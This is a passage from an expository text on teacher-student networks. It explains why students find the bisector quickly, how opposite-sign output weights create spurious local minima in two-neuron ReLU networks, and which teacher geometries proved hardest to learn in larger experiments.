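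The information exponent explains this order. The sum of the teachers' outputs has a linear part along the bisector, so that direction has exponent 1. The sum doesn't change if we swap the two teachers, so it is an even function of the input's coordinate along v₁ − v₂ and has no linear part in that direction. This gives the direction exponent 2, as in phase retrieval. The students therefore find the bisector quickly and escape from it more slowly, although Li and colleagues prove a time that grows only as log d for a suitably structured start.

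The result depends on both teachers' output weights having the same sign. A neuron's output weight multiplies its output before the network adds the outputs up. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) assume ReLU neurons without biases, unlimited Gaussian data, and student output weights that always take their best values, which reduces the loss to a function of two angles. If the teachers' output weights are 1 and 1, the loss has no local minima besides the global one. If they are −1 and 1, it has spurious local minima at which both students align with the same teacher. The larger the angle between the teachers, the fewer starting points lead to such a minimum.

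These spurious minima occur even with exact labels and unlimited data. The 1995 theorem rules out such minima for a single neuron with an increasing activation. Its proof requires the student's output to move steadily away from the label as the weights move away from the teacher's, which can fail with two neurons because one neuron's output can rise while the other's falls.

In larger networks, opposite signs don't by themselves make a teacher hard to learn. Sandbrink and colleagues trained students on teachers with 2 to 16 neurons and counted a run as successful if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. In almost every setting, the easiest teachers had widely spread directions and equal numbers of positive and negative output weights. The hardest had neurons in a narrow cone, all with output weight 1 but with different biases. Students of the hard teachers mostly failed in another way, by moving the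 corner of a ReLU beyond the range of the data, where the neuron is always off or always linear. This failure can't occur in the two-neuron analysis because it has no biases and its Gaussian inputs are unbounded. Tanh networks gave similar results, with the same ranking of the three kinds of teacher compared.
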